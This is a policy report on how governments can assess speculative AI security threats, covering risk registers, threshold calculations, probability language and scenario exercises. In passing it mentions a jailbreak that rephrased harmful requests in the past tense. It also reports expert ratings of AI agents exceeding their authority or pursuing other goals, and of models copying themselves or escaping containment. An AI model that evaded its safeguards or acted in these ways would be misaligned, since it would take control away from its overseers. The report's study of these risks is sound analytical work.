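# How governments can assess speculative AI security threats without overreacting

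## What counts as a speculative AI security threat, and the two errors in judging it

A speculative AI security threat is a harm that someone could plausibly cause with artificial intelligence but that has happened rarely or never, so past frequency is a poor guide to its likelihood. Examples include a largely automated attack on a country's electricity supply and a terrorist cell building a chemical weapon with a chatbot's help. Many other harms from AI fall outside this definition because they already happen often enough that officials can at least begin to count them. Criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that hackers, some linked to states, use it in real cyberattacks.

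A threat assessment is an official judgement of who could cause a harm, how they could do it, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Governments decide separately how to respond. Intelligence services, counter-terrorism police and national cyber agencies assess particular attackers and methods, while central government emergency planners compare the risk of attacks with that of floods, pandemics and other disasters. Technical bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test the AI models.

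### The terms

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a risk as a situation with exposure to detrimental impacts, and a threat as a malicious risk "involving an actor with intent". A hazard needs no intent. The risk lexicon of OPSS, Britain's product-safety regulator, defines it as "a potential source of harm". An AI system that shuts a water pump because of a software fault is a hazard, and a saboteur who uses the same system to shut the pump is a threat. The difference matters because a saboteur, unlike a hazard, can study the defences.

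A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do damage, such as an unpatched control system or a hospital with no way of working on paper. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Because the three are multiplied, even a very capable attacker poses little risk to a power grid whose engineers can quickly go back to manual control.

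Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs within a stated period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, part of Britain's public register of national emergencies, give it as the percentage chance that a scenario happens at least once in that period. The length of the period is easy to overlook, but it matters because a steady 2% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over five years. Impact is how bad the event would be, in deaths, money, disrupted services and so on.

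Deep uncertainty is harder to define. It covers two conditions: probabilities that no one can justify and a list of outcomes that no one can finish. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the first with a six-sided die. If you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But the unseen faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the true chance could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. Your uncertainty comes partly from the randomness of the roll and partly from your ignorance of half the die. Lohn argues that with AI catastrophes, ignorance is by far the larger source. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the second condition also holds for the most advanced AI, because nobody can complete the list of harmful events that would need probabilities, just as if nobody knew how many faces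 the die had.

### Why AI threats are hard to assess

The most obvious problem is that speculative threats lack a base rate, the frequency of an event among comparable past cases. Ordinary computer intrusions are common enough for statistics, as Lohn notes, but AI-run blackouts are not. An analyst who borrows a base rate from elsewhere has to choose which cases to count, such as all cyberattacks on utilities or only those that cut the power, and that choice can determine the answer before the analysis starts.

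AI capabilities also advance while officials write. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend holds and an assessment takes a year to draft, clear and publish, leading systems will by then be able to complete tasks of this kind that are three to eight times as long.

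Adversaries also adapt. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who got round a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. An attacker who meets a safeguard can likewise find a way round it, switch to a model without it, or pick an easier target. Any estimate of how well a defence works will therefore go out of date.

Much of the best evidence is secret, sometimes for good reason. According to *AISN #87* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed a few days later that they had each found weaknesses. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but withholding them means that most of the organisations under pressure to replace their encryption have to take the warning on trust. Governments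 know more than the public but less than the companies, because their experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel.

Many of the people who supply the evidence gain from alarm or from reassurance. The Federation of American Scientists describes a school of thought that regards the grandest claims about superintelligence as a way to keep investment flowing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that an article urging a high standard of evidence for AI regulation had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The paper compares such calls with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' long insistence that the science was not yet settled. A developer can have both interests, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, but the company still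 has to persuade customers that it is safe. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a reason to check them against independent data, which may not exist for AI.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Under these conditions a government will make mistakes. Each will be either a false alarm, where it acts against a threat that would never have materialised or would have been far smaller than expected, or a missed warning, where it fails to act against a threat that does materialise.

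A false alarm can do harm beyond the money spent on it. The UK government warns in its annex that disproportionate public anxiety could lead people not to adopt generative AI and so miss some of its benefits. Bengio and colleagues worry that ineffective measures could become entrenched. People may also be less likely to believe the next warning, and labelling a measure as a security matter can shield it from ordinary political challenge.

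When a government misses a real threat, the attack does its damage, and frightened legislators may then do more by passing rushed laws. Governments usually miss such threats because no attack has happened yet. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986. Years without an attack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance of an attack is 2%, the chance of ten years without one is 82%. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, it is 98%. A decade without an attack therefore does little to distinguish between the two threats, although one is ten times as likely as the other in any given year.

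Even in hindsight, a government can't always tell whether it judged a threat correctly. If it hardens its power grid and no attack comes, the work may have deterred attackers, or there may have been no attackers. With the evidence fixed, a government can reduce one error only by making more of the other, so a lower bar for action means fewer missed warnings and more false alarms.

### A threshold for action

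How high should the bar be? A simple rule gives a first answer. Let p be the probability of the attack over the period that the measure covers, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss that the measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure the expected loss is p × L. With it, the government expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L and also pays C. The measure is worth having when the second total is smaller, which reduces to:

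p × e × L > C

Suppose backup control equipment for the grid costs £50 million, a successful attack would cost £10 billion, and the equipment would avert a quarter of that damage. Then the damage averted, e × L, is £2.5 billion, and the threshold is £50 million divided by £2.5 billion, or 2%. The government should buy the equipment if the probability of a successful attack is above 2%.

On the verbal scale in the UK annex, "remote chance" covers everything from 0 to 5%, so a minister given an assessment in those words can't tell whether the threat is above or below the 2% threshold. Because that threshold is low, a measure can be worth taking even though the attack will almost certainly never come, and most sensible precautions of this kind will look like false alarms afterwards.

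Now suppose that the analysts' best estimate is 2% but that they trust it only to within a factor of ten either way. If the true figure is 0.2%, the equipment averts £5 million of expected loss and is a waste of money, but if it is 20%, the equipment averts £500 million and is a bargain. An official determined never to waste money would wait for a best estimate of 20%, when the bottom of the range reaches 2%, while one determined never to miss an attack would act on a best estimate of 0.2%, when the top of the range reaches 2%. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 100, and the rule doesn't determine which official is right.

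If a government averages over the range, treating every probability between 0.2% and 20% as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, it gets about 4.3%, more than double the best estimate. Wide uncertainty is therefore not in itself a reason for inaction. But the average depends mostly on the top of the range, which has the least evidence behind it, so anyone who can stretch the upper bound can justify the measure.

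The same thing happens with L. If the imagined loss rises from £10 billion to £10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.002%, which no analyst can distinguish from zero. The estimate of e is no more certain. If attackers adapt and the equipment averts only 5% of the damage, the threshold for the original loss rises to 10%.

Researchers also disagree about whether p means anything here. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction through AI is so unlike any past event that numerical estimates of its likelihood are not justified enough to guide policy. Lohn shares some of this worry. He cites a study in which a "concerned" group and a group of sceptics differed 250-fold on the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe, and he shows that the same figure can reflect very different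 amounts of evidence. An expert's 25% might rest on solid evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and the rest away, or on very little evidence that happens to split in the same proportion.

These arguments are strongest for extinction and weaker for an attack on a grid, because engineers know a good deal about how grids work. If a government accepts the figures for cost, loss and effectiveness, and cost is its only objection, then by turning down the £50 million equipment it acts as if p is below 2%, even if it never estimates p. The rule is probably more useful in reverse. A government can work out what probability would justify the measure, then ask whether the evidence can place the threat clearly above or below it. Even then, the rule leaves out who bears the cost, how the measure affects civil liberties, and whether the same money would do more against another danger.

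### The evidence dilemma

The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but governments can instead wait and learn more. The International AI Safety Report, a series that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Its original wording, reproduced in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), says that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly. The UN panel reached much the same position in July 2026.

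If p in the grid example is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, it averages 2%, and the government can expect only to break even by buying the equipment now. Waiting for a study that reveals the right figure would let it buy only if p is 3.8%, in which case the £50 million equipment averts an expected £95 million in losses. A 50% chance of that £45 million gain makes the study worth up to £22.5 million, provided the result arrives before the attackers do and the equipment works just as well when bought later.

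Both conditions can fail with AI, and people who accept the dilemma still disagree about how often they do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, concedes that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It defers some other risks until more is known. Casper and colleagues add that too high a standard of proof can prevent governments from collecting the evidence needed to meet it.

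Some measures ease the dilemma because they are temporary and produce evidence. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited a preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and released it to the public on 9 July. A delay like that is far less disruptive than a ban, and officials learn something whatever the tests find.

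### The kinds of evidence

Governments can use seven kinds of evidence to assess a speculative threat. They address different terms of the rule, so a strong result about one term can leave another very uncertain.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can help to answer | Term it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario exercises | By what route could an attack unfold, and where would the response fail? | L and e |
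| Capability trends | Which steps of an attack can AI systems carry out, and how fast is that changing? | p |
| Controlled experiments | How much better do people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had? | p |
| Incident records | What have attackers done with AI so far, and what damage followed? | p and L |
| Expert judgement | What probabilities do specialists give, and how far apart are they? | p and L |
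| The record of past assessments | How often did earlier warnings and reassurances prove right? | How far to trust an estimate of p |
| Studies of the security label | What else changes in policy once officials call something a security threat? | C |

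## How governments grade a threat: risk registers and intelligence assessments

Ministers rarely see the raw evidence about a threat. Officials first turn it into a grade, so that a minister with one budget can compare a cyberattack on a water company with a flood or an epidemic. Britain records these grades in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and its public version, the National Risk Register. Intelligence agencies grade threats in sentences instead, using fixed words for probability and stating separately how good the evidence is.

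### How a risk register works

The government department responsible for a risk first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Every risk gets one so that officials don't compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another.

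The July 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register added a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which an attacker gets into a water company's control systems and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and a large population faces major disruption to water and sewage services that could take several months to fix.

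The department then estimates how likely the scenario is. For accidents and natural hazards it gives the chance of at least one occurrence in five years, using data and models. For attacks the period is two years, because attackers change their plans faster than rivers do. There is usually too little data on attacks to model, so, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. They estimate impact on seven dimensions, among them human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combine those as well. Both results become scores from 1 to 5. These are the likelihood bands in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), with two of its indicators of impact:

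| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Finally, officials plot the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. The water attack scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores. On each risk's page, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain the government is.

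The matrix makes risks easy to compare, but the comparison may mislead because it covers two years for attacks and five for floods. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, while a flood with the same yearly chance has a nearly 10% chance over five years and scores 4. The bands are also too wide for some decisions, since a score of 3 doesn't show whether a threat is above or below the earlier 2% threshold for grid equipment.

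### Where AI appears in the British system

AI is not plotted as a separate risk on the matrix. The 2026 register covers 95 risks, all of them "acute", meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. The government classes the impact of AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. AI still affects the matrix indirectly, because departments must show at every update how chronic risks make acute ones worse, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). The guide gives the example that AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out.

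The UK government covers chronic risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. It describes 26 risks and gives none a probability, because officials concluded that probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic, enduring problems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks affect one another. The AI entry warns that easier access to AI, particularly to open-source models, could empower less sophisticated attackers, and it lists an AI arms race among the longer-term uncertainties. The map links AI to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and notes that someone might use the most advanced AI to design a bioweapon.

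In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include AI systems that escape human control. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, that the technology department's separate AI risk register already included them.

This division of labour suits lost jobs or declining trust, which happen gradually, but it is less suited to an AI-designed pathogen or an escaped AI system, since either could cause the kind of sudden emergency the main register exists for. The existing entries for biological attacks would cover the pathogen, but a single likelihood score combines AI's contribution with everything else that affects such an attack. If the score stays the same from one edition to the next, AI may have made no difference, or better policing may have cancelled out its effect.

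### Sixty-four experts try the method on AI

In 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, scored AI threats, which the British register does not do. Australia has no national risk assessment, so the organisation borrowed the British method and asked 64 experts in AI and governance to apply it in an exercise called the AI Legislation Stress Test. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published in The Strategist that September, sets out the results.

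The experts rated five threats:

- **Unreliable agent actions:** people rely on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, which turn out to be incompetent or make things up.
- **Unauthorised AI behaviour:** a user gives an agent one goal and it pursues another, or exceeds its authority.
- **Open-weight model misuse:** someone takes a model that anyone can download and removes its safety measures or makes it more dangerous.
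- **Access to dangerous capabilities:** AI makes it easier for more people to carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, for instance because it copies itself or gets round containment.

The experts estimated how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs) within five years, and how severe the harm would be. Access to dangerous capabilities ranked highest, with a likelihood of 40–50% and a severity of 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in damage a year in Australia. The experts put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%. The authors compare this threat with a pandemic in the British register for both likelihood and consequence. They judge that all five threats exceed traditional dangers such as terrorist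 attacks on public transport.

Between 78% and 93% of the experts, depending on the threat, also called the Australian government's current measures inadequate. The figure was 86% for open-weight misuse and 80% for unauthorised actions by agents, according to a press release from the campaign group Australians for AI Safety, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

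The comparison with British risks is less reliable than it looks because the Australian experts estimated the likelihood of every threat over five years, while the British register uses two years for attacks. If the yearly chance is steady, 40–50% over five years is about 18–24% over two, which lowers the top-ranked threat's likelihood score from 5 to 4. If AI is making the threat grow, the figure for the first two years would be lower still.

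The bar for harm also differs. Nine deaths is about where a British score of 2, "limited", begins. A British department estimates the chance of the specific scenario whose damage it describes, whereas the Australians estimated the chance of any event above a low bar and then gave a severity several steps higher. Combining that chance with that severity is fair only if the severity is typical of events above the bar. If most of those events would kill a dozen people, pairing a 40–50% chance with several hundred deaths greatly overstates the risk.

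The estimates may also reflect who was asked, since people who work on AI governance may be more worried than other security specialists. The authors were also arguing for new legislation and an Australian AI safety institute. Neither point makes the estimates wrong, but there is little history to check them against. The ranking of the five threats is probably more useful than the estimates themselves, because the same people rated all five over the same period and against the same standard.

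### What a register handles badly

Critics often complain that a single worst-case scenario hides the range of possible outcomes. Before Covid-19, British officials based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza. They have since widened their planning to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

Small attacks could cause most of the damage from AI-assisted attacks. Suppose a major attack has a 10% chance of happening over two years and would cost £500 million, which makes the expected loss £50 million. If AI also makes possible 300 minor attacks costing £1 million each in the same period, they add £300 million. A risk register that plots only the major attack would leave out £300 million of the £350 million expected loss.

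Officials can reply that the scenario is meant to set a level of preparation, not to serve as a forecast. The government now writes several scenarios for a risk when the impacts or the planning would differ substantially. It also plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of water. Water tankers are just as useful whether or not a chatbot helped the attacker. This argument is a good defence of registers as a guide to emergency response, but a weaker defence of them as a guide to prevention, because restricting access to an AI model only helps if attackers need the model.

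The scales also don't distinguish between risks within their top bands. Every likelihood above 25% scores 5, so if AI raised the chance of some attack from 30% to 90%, its score would not change. An attack that killed 2,000 people would get the same fatality score as one that killed two million. The government explains that the top likelihood band starts so low because the register deals with relatively unlikely events. That is reasonable for sorting floods and rail crashes, but anyone deciding how much to spend on a fast-growing or extreme threat needs the estimates behind the scores.

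New threats are harder still to score, because a department has to produce a percentage even when it has no past cases to go on. Wide uncertainty lines are honest but not very informative. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggested after the 2023 edition that the government should assess vulnerability alongside likelihood, looking at existing safeguards, plans for a crisis and how fast the risk could develop. This seems particularly well suited to speculative threats, because inspectors can check for vulnerabilities before any attacker exists, for example by finding out whether a water company's staff can run the pumps by hand. The government does consider vulnerability when it scores attacks, but only as part of the likelihood score.

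It has also tried to make the system faster by having departments reassess risks whenever the evidence changes, instead of in fixed rounds as before. This helps with an AI threat that develops over months, but only if someone is monitoring the evidence.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American security agencies have long used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which separates factors that a likelihood score combines. The Federation of American Scientists applied it to AI in May 2026 in a briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. Its central point is that AI can raise all three terms at once, and it uses cyberattacks as the example. AI makes existing enemies more capable by speeding up the search for targets and the writing of code to break into them. It exploits human weakness through deception tailored to each victim. And because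 computer systems depend on one another, even a limited attack can spread into a much larger failure.

Some invented numbers show how these effects compound. Let threat be the chance that someone seriously attacks a country's water supply within two years, say 20%. Let vulnerability be the chance that the attack succeeds, 10%, and let the consequence be a loss of £1 billion. The expected loss is:

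0.20 × 0.10 × £1 billion = £20 million

If AI raises each term by half, the result is:

0.30 × 0.15 × £1.5 billion = £67.5 million

Three moderate increases have more than tripled the risk. The formula also shows where a government can intervene. The government may be unable to stop foreign hackers from using AI, but if manual controls cut the loss from £1.5 billion to £500 million, the expected loss falls to £22.5 million, close to its original level.

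The Federation warns readers not to take the formula literally, because the three terms are not independent. Attackers adapt to the defences they find. Suppose an attack would succeed 18% of the time against one water company and 2% of the time against another. The average vulnerability is 10%, which gives the £20 million above. But an attacker who can tell which company is weaker will choose that one, which raises the expected loss to 0.20 × 0.18 × £1 billion, or £36 million. AI that is good at finding weak targets would therefore raise the risk even if it made no individual break-in easier.

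Multiplying scores instead of quantities makes matters worse. The British government plots its likelihood and impact scores without multiplying them, but a reader may be tempted to. A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact has a product of 12, and one that scores 2 and 5 has a product of 10. But the first could be a 10% chance of losing £300 million, an expected loss of £30 million, and the second a 0.5% chance of losing £50 billion, an expected loss of £250 million. The risk with the lower product would then have an expected loss more than eight times as large.

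This happens because each extra point multiplies the likelihood by about five or the cost by ten. Adding the scores would make more sense, and would at least rank these two risks equally, at 7 each. But each square would still cover a wide range of risks. For a likelihood of 4 and a cost in the hundreds of millions, the expected loss can be anything from £5 million to £250 million. These problems are especially likely to affect speculative AI threats, since many of them combine a very low likelihood with a very high impact.

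### Probability words and confidence

Intelligence analysts usually give their conclusions in words rather than scores or formulas. Their reports tend to open with key judgements, a few sentences that state the main conclusions. An invented example reads: "It is unlikely that a criminal group will use AI to black out a British city before 2029. We have low confidence in this judgement."

"Unlikely" has an official meaning for British and American intelligence analysts. British analysts take it from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official in charge of analytical standards. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version has a similar list of terms. The British figures below come from the 2025 register.

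| British term | Probability | American term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 5–25% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic probability | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

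The American and British lists of probability terms differ slightly. An American analyst can call a 22% chance "unlikely", while a British one should call it "highly unlikely". The British yardstick also has gaps between its ranges, so it has no approved term for a 37% chance.

Agencies adopted such lists because analysts had used the same words to mean different odds. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office that produced the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

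ICD 203 gives each probability term a numerical range, but readers may never have seen the list. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle, Hannah Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people statements containing the terms and compared the probabilities they inferred with the official ranges. Without any guide, the two matched only 32% of the time on average, compared with 66% when the numbers appeared in brackets straight after the words. A link to the full table or a pop-up note did not substantially improve the match. Ministers and intelligence officers, who were not the participants, may know the terms better, but adding the numbers takes so little effort that it is worth doing for them too.

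David Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that readers in 24 countries tended to take the probability words of the UN's climate panel as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. If the same holds for security warnings, people will read "remote chance" as more than 0–5%, which is likely to cause false alarms about the threats with the least evidence.

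The British government's own likelihood labels are confusing. Its 2026 guide describes the 5–25% likelihood of a new pandemic as "High", because it scores 4 out of 5, but the same range is "highly unlikely" on the yardstick. Both labels are defensible, since "High" is relative to other emergencies and "highly unlikely" is in absolute terms, but they could lead to very different newspaper stories.

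Confidence, unlike probability, describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, and analysts usually rate it high, moderate or low. Lohn's two experts both gave an estimate of 25%, but their confidence levels would differ because one had solid evidence and the other had very little. New evidence should barely move the first expert's estimate but could completely change the second's. Under ICD 203, analysts should not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers easily mistake "high confidence" for "high probability".

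The directive also requires analysts to describe their sources, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier judgements. Separating information from assumptions may be the most valuable of these rules for speculative AI threats. An assessment might combine solid information that a model can find software flaws with an assumption that a hostile group would know how to use them. A reader who sees only the final judgement of "unlikely" cannot tell how much it depends on the assumption.

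### AI in the US Annual Threat Assessment

The best-known product of the American system is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes for Congress and the public. The March 2026 edition covers AI at much greater length than the 2024 and 2025 editions. It calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", names China as the most capable competitor to the United States, and notes that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It also warns that autonomous weapons pose dangers that need careful engineering before anyone deploys the weapons widely.

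Readers of the 2026 US intelligence assessment disagreed about whether it treated AI as a threat in its own right. Defense One's headline, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), put AI among the top threats, but the article described it more as a force that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups than as a separate danger. Montgomery and Yang (2026), analysts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also took the second view in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*. They approved of the treatment of AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries, but thought the assessment as a whole understated the danger from those adversaries.

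Both readings have some merit, because the assessment gives AI great prominence without presenting it as an enemy. But prominence alone doesn't show how serious a threat is. A topic can fill more pages because the danger has grown, because the technology matters to the economy, or because politicians keep asking about it. Defense One reports that AI had taken a growing share of attention in the White House and the Defense Department over the previous year.

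If AI is a top threat in its own right, the natural response is a programme aimed at AI. If it magnifies old threats, officials should go back to their estimates for each adversary and ask how much AI changes them, much as British departments are supposed to do with their acute risks. The evidence that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, gave to senators fits the second approach better. She described an operation in August 2025 in which the perpetrators used an AI tool to commit an old crime, extorting governments, hospitals and emergency services.

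A threat's omission from an assessment is as hard to interpret as its prominence, and doesn't necessarily mean the threat has gone away. In 2024, intelligence leaders spoke at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. The 2026 assessment contains no meaningful discussion of either, according to Defense One, although AI-made disinformation had spread in the meantime and European officials were still warning about it. The outlet points out that the Trump administration had been dismantling government work against misinformation in the interim, which raises the question of how independent the assessors were.

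## Scenario exercises: what imagined attacks can and cannot show

Official assessments can also miss a threat because nobody has thought of it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 listed a failure of imagination among the US government's main faults, and it wanted agencies to imagine attacks routinely. Supporters of scenario exercises, in which officials and experts work through invented events, still rely on that argument. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) reports similar warnings about new technology. By contrast, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (Lawson, 2026) argues that stories of technological doom helped to distract the United States from Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials are making the same mistake with AI.

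History gives both sides some support. Before 2001, American air-defence planners had imagined hijackers using aircraft as weapons, but in their exercises the planes came from overseas. The planes hijacked on September 11 were on domestic flights.

### Kinds of exercise

A scenario is a concrete, internally consistent account of how events might unfold. People use scenarios to explore possibilities or test plans, not to predict the future. The broadest scenarios describe the whole world several years from now, such as one where anyone can download a very powerful AI model. A department can use such a scenario to check whether a policy would still work in that world. An attack scenario is much narrower. It follows one attacker through one attack so that analysts can see which steps would be hardest and what evidence to look for.

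In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle a real emergency respond to an invented one while the organisers feed them news. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, and the organisers concluded that the country was not ready for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Officials can learn a lot about their response from an exercise like this, but almost nothing about how likely the emergency is. What they learn about their response helps them estimate L and e in the rule for action.

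Governments also commission fiction. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry announced it would recruit science-fiction writers to imagine threats its own planners might miss. A story can get busy people to think about an unfamiliar danger and may suggest a weakness worth checking. But writers choose events partly for drama, so the plot is not evidence of what attackers will do.

### The British futures for AI

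The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote a set of broad scenarios for the future in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. It consulted over 70 experts from industry, universities and government for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to AI's future and that nobody can predict with confidence: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

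For each of five uncertainties, the team defined two plausible extremes for 2030, giving 32 possible combinations. Some of these are incoherent, so the team checked each extreme against those of the other uncertainties, a technique called morphological analysis. There are only 40 such pairs to check, and ruling out one removes eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen combinations remained. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a story about each.

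In the AI "Wild West" scenario, many organisations and states run moderately capable systems, and more tools designed for malicious use appear. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable open-source models, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm. In AI Disappoints, progress is slower than many people expected.

The experts voted for variety, so a scenario's place in the final five doesn't mean it is likely. GO-Science also left out largely benign futures, to give departments difficult problems to practise on, and assumed that the British government would introduce no new policies. The five scenarios are therefore gloomier than a fair sample of possible futures would be. GO-Science acknowledges this, and also that it worked quickly, which may have led it to miss some evidence.

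By 2026 the scenarios needed replacing. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) has six uncertainties, because the team now treats job losses separately from how widely people use AI. Each uncertainty has a five-point scale, which would allow 15,625 combinations, from which the team again chose five.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures contain most harms |
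| Open Frontier | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Security measures struggle to contain many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | International standards keep systems mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks | Fairly strong, but job losses cause economic tension |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks |

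Suppose a department wants the leading AI companies to check the identity of anyone who uses their models for biology. This could work well in Augmented Growth. It would probably fail in Open Frontier, because people who wanted to avoid the check could download a good enough model elsewhere. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same level of AI capability, so comparing them also shows the department that its policy depends more on who can get the models than on how capable the models are. The department can learn this without knowing which future will happen.

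GO-Science decided not to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that collecting data and calculating probabilities can't remove deep uncertainty. Estimating would also be difficult in practice because the scenarios overlap. The real future could combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

Leaving out probabilities is reasonable for finding weak policies but less helpful for deciding which ones to fix. If a policy fails only in Take-Off and would cost £100 million to repair, the department needs some idea of how likely Take-Off is. If GO-Science doesn't give officials a probability, they will have to supply their own, perhaps without noticing. They might treat all five scenarios as equally likely, with no evidence that they are.

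### A Canadian workshop on extreme futures

Canadian officials took part in an exercise that gave more weight to extremes. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held the one-day exercise in Ottawa with about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the design and results.

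The organisers considered five speeds of AI progress, from a stall to exponential growth. They also asked whether people could reliably control the AI, and whether the most advanced systems would belong to many developers, a few rivals or only one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

- AI Stall: AI hardly improves but many more people and companies use it.
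- Precarious Precipice: AI outperforms humans at many tasks and might suddenly leap further ahead.
- Hypercompetition: two or more rivals each control a superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human abilities.
- Hyperpower: a single company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence.

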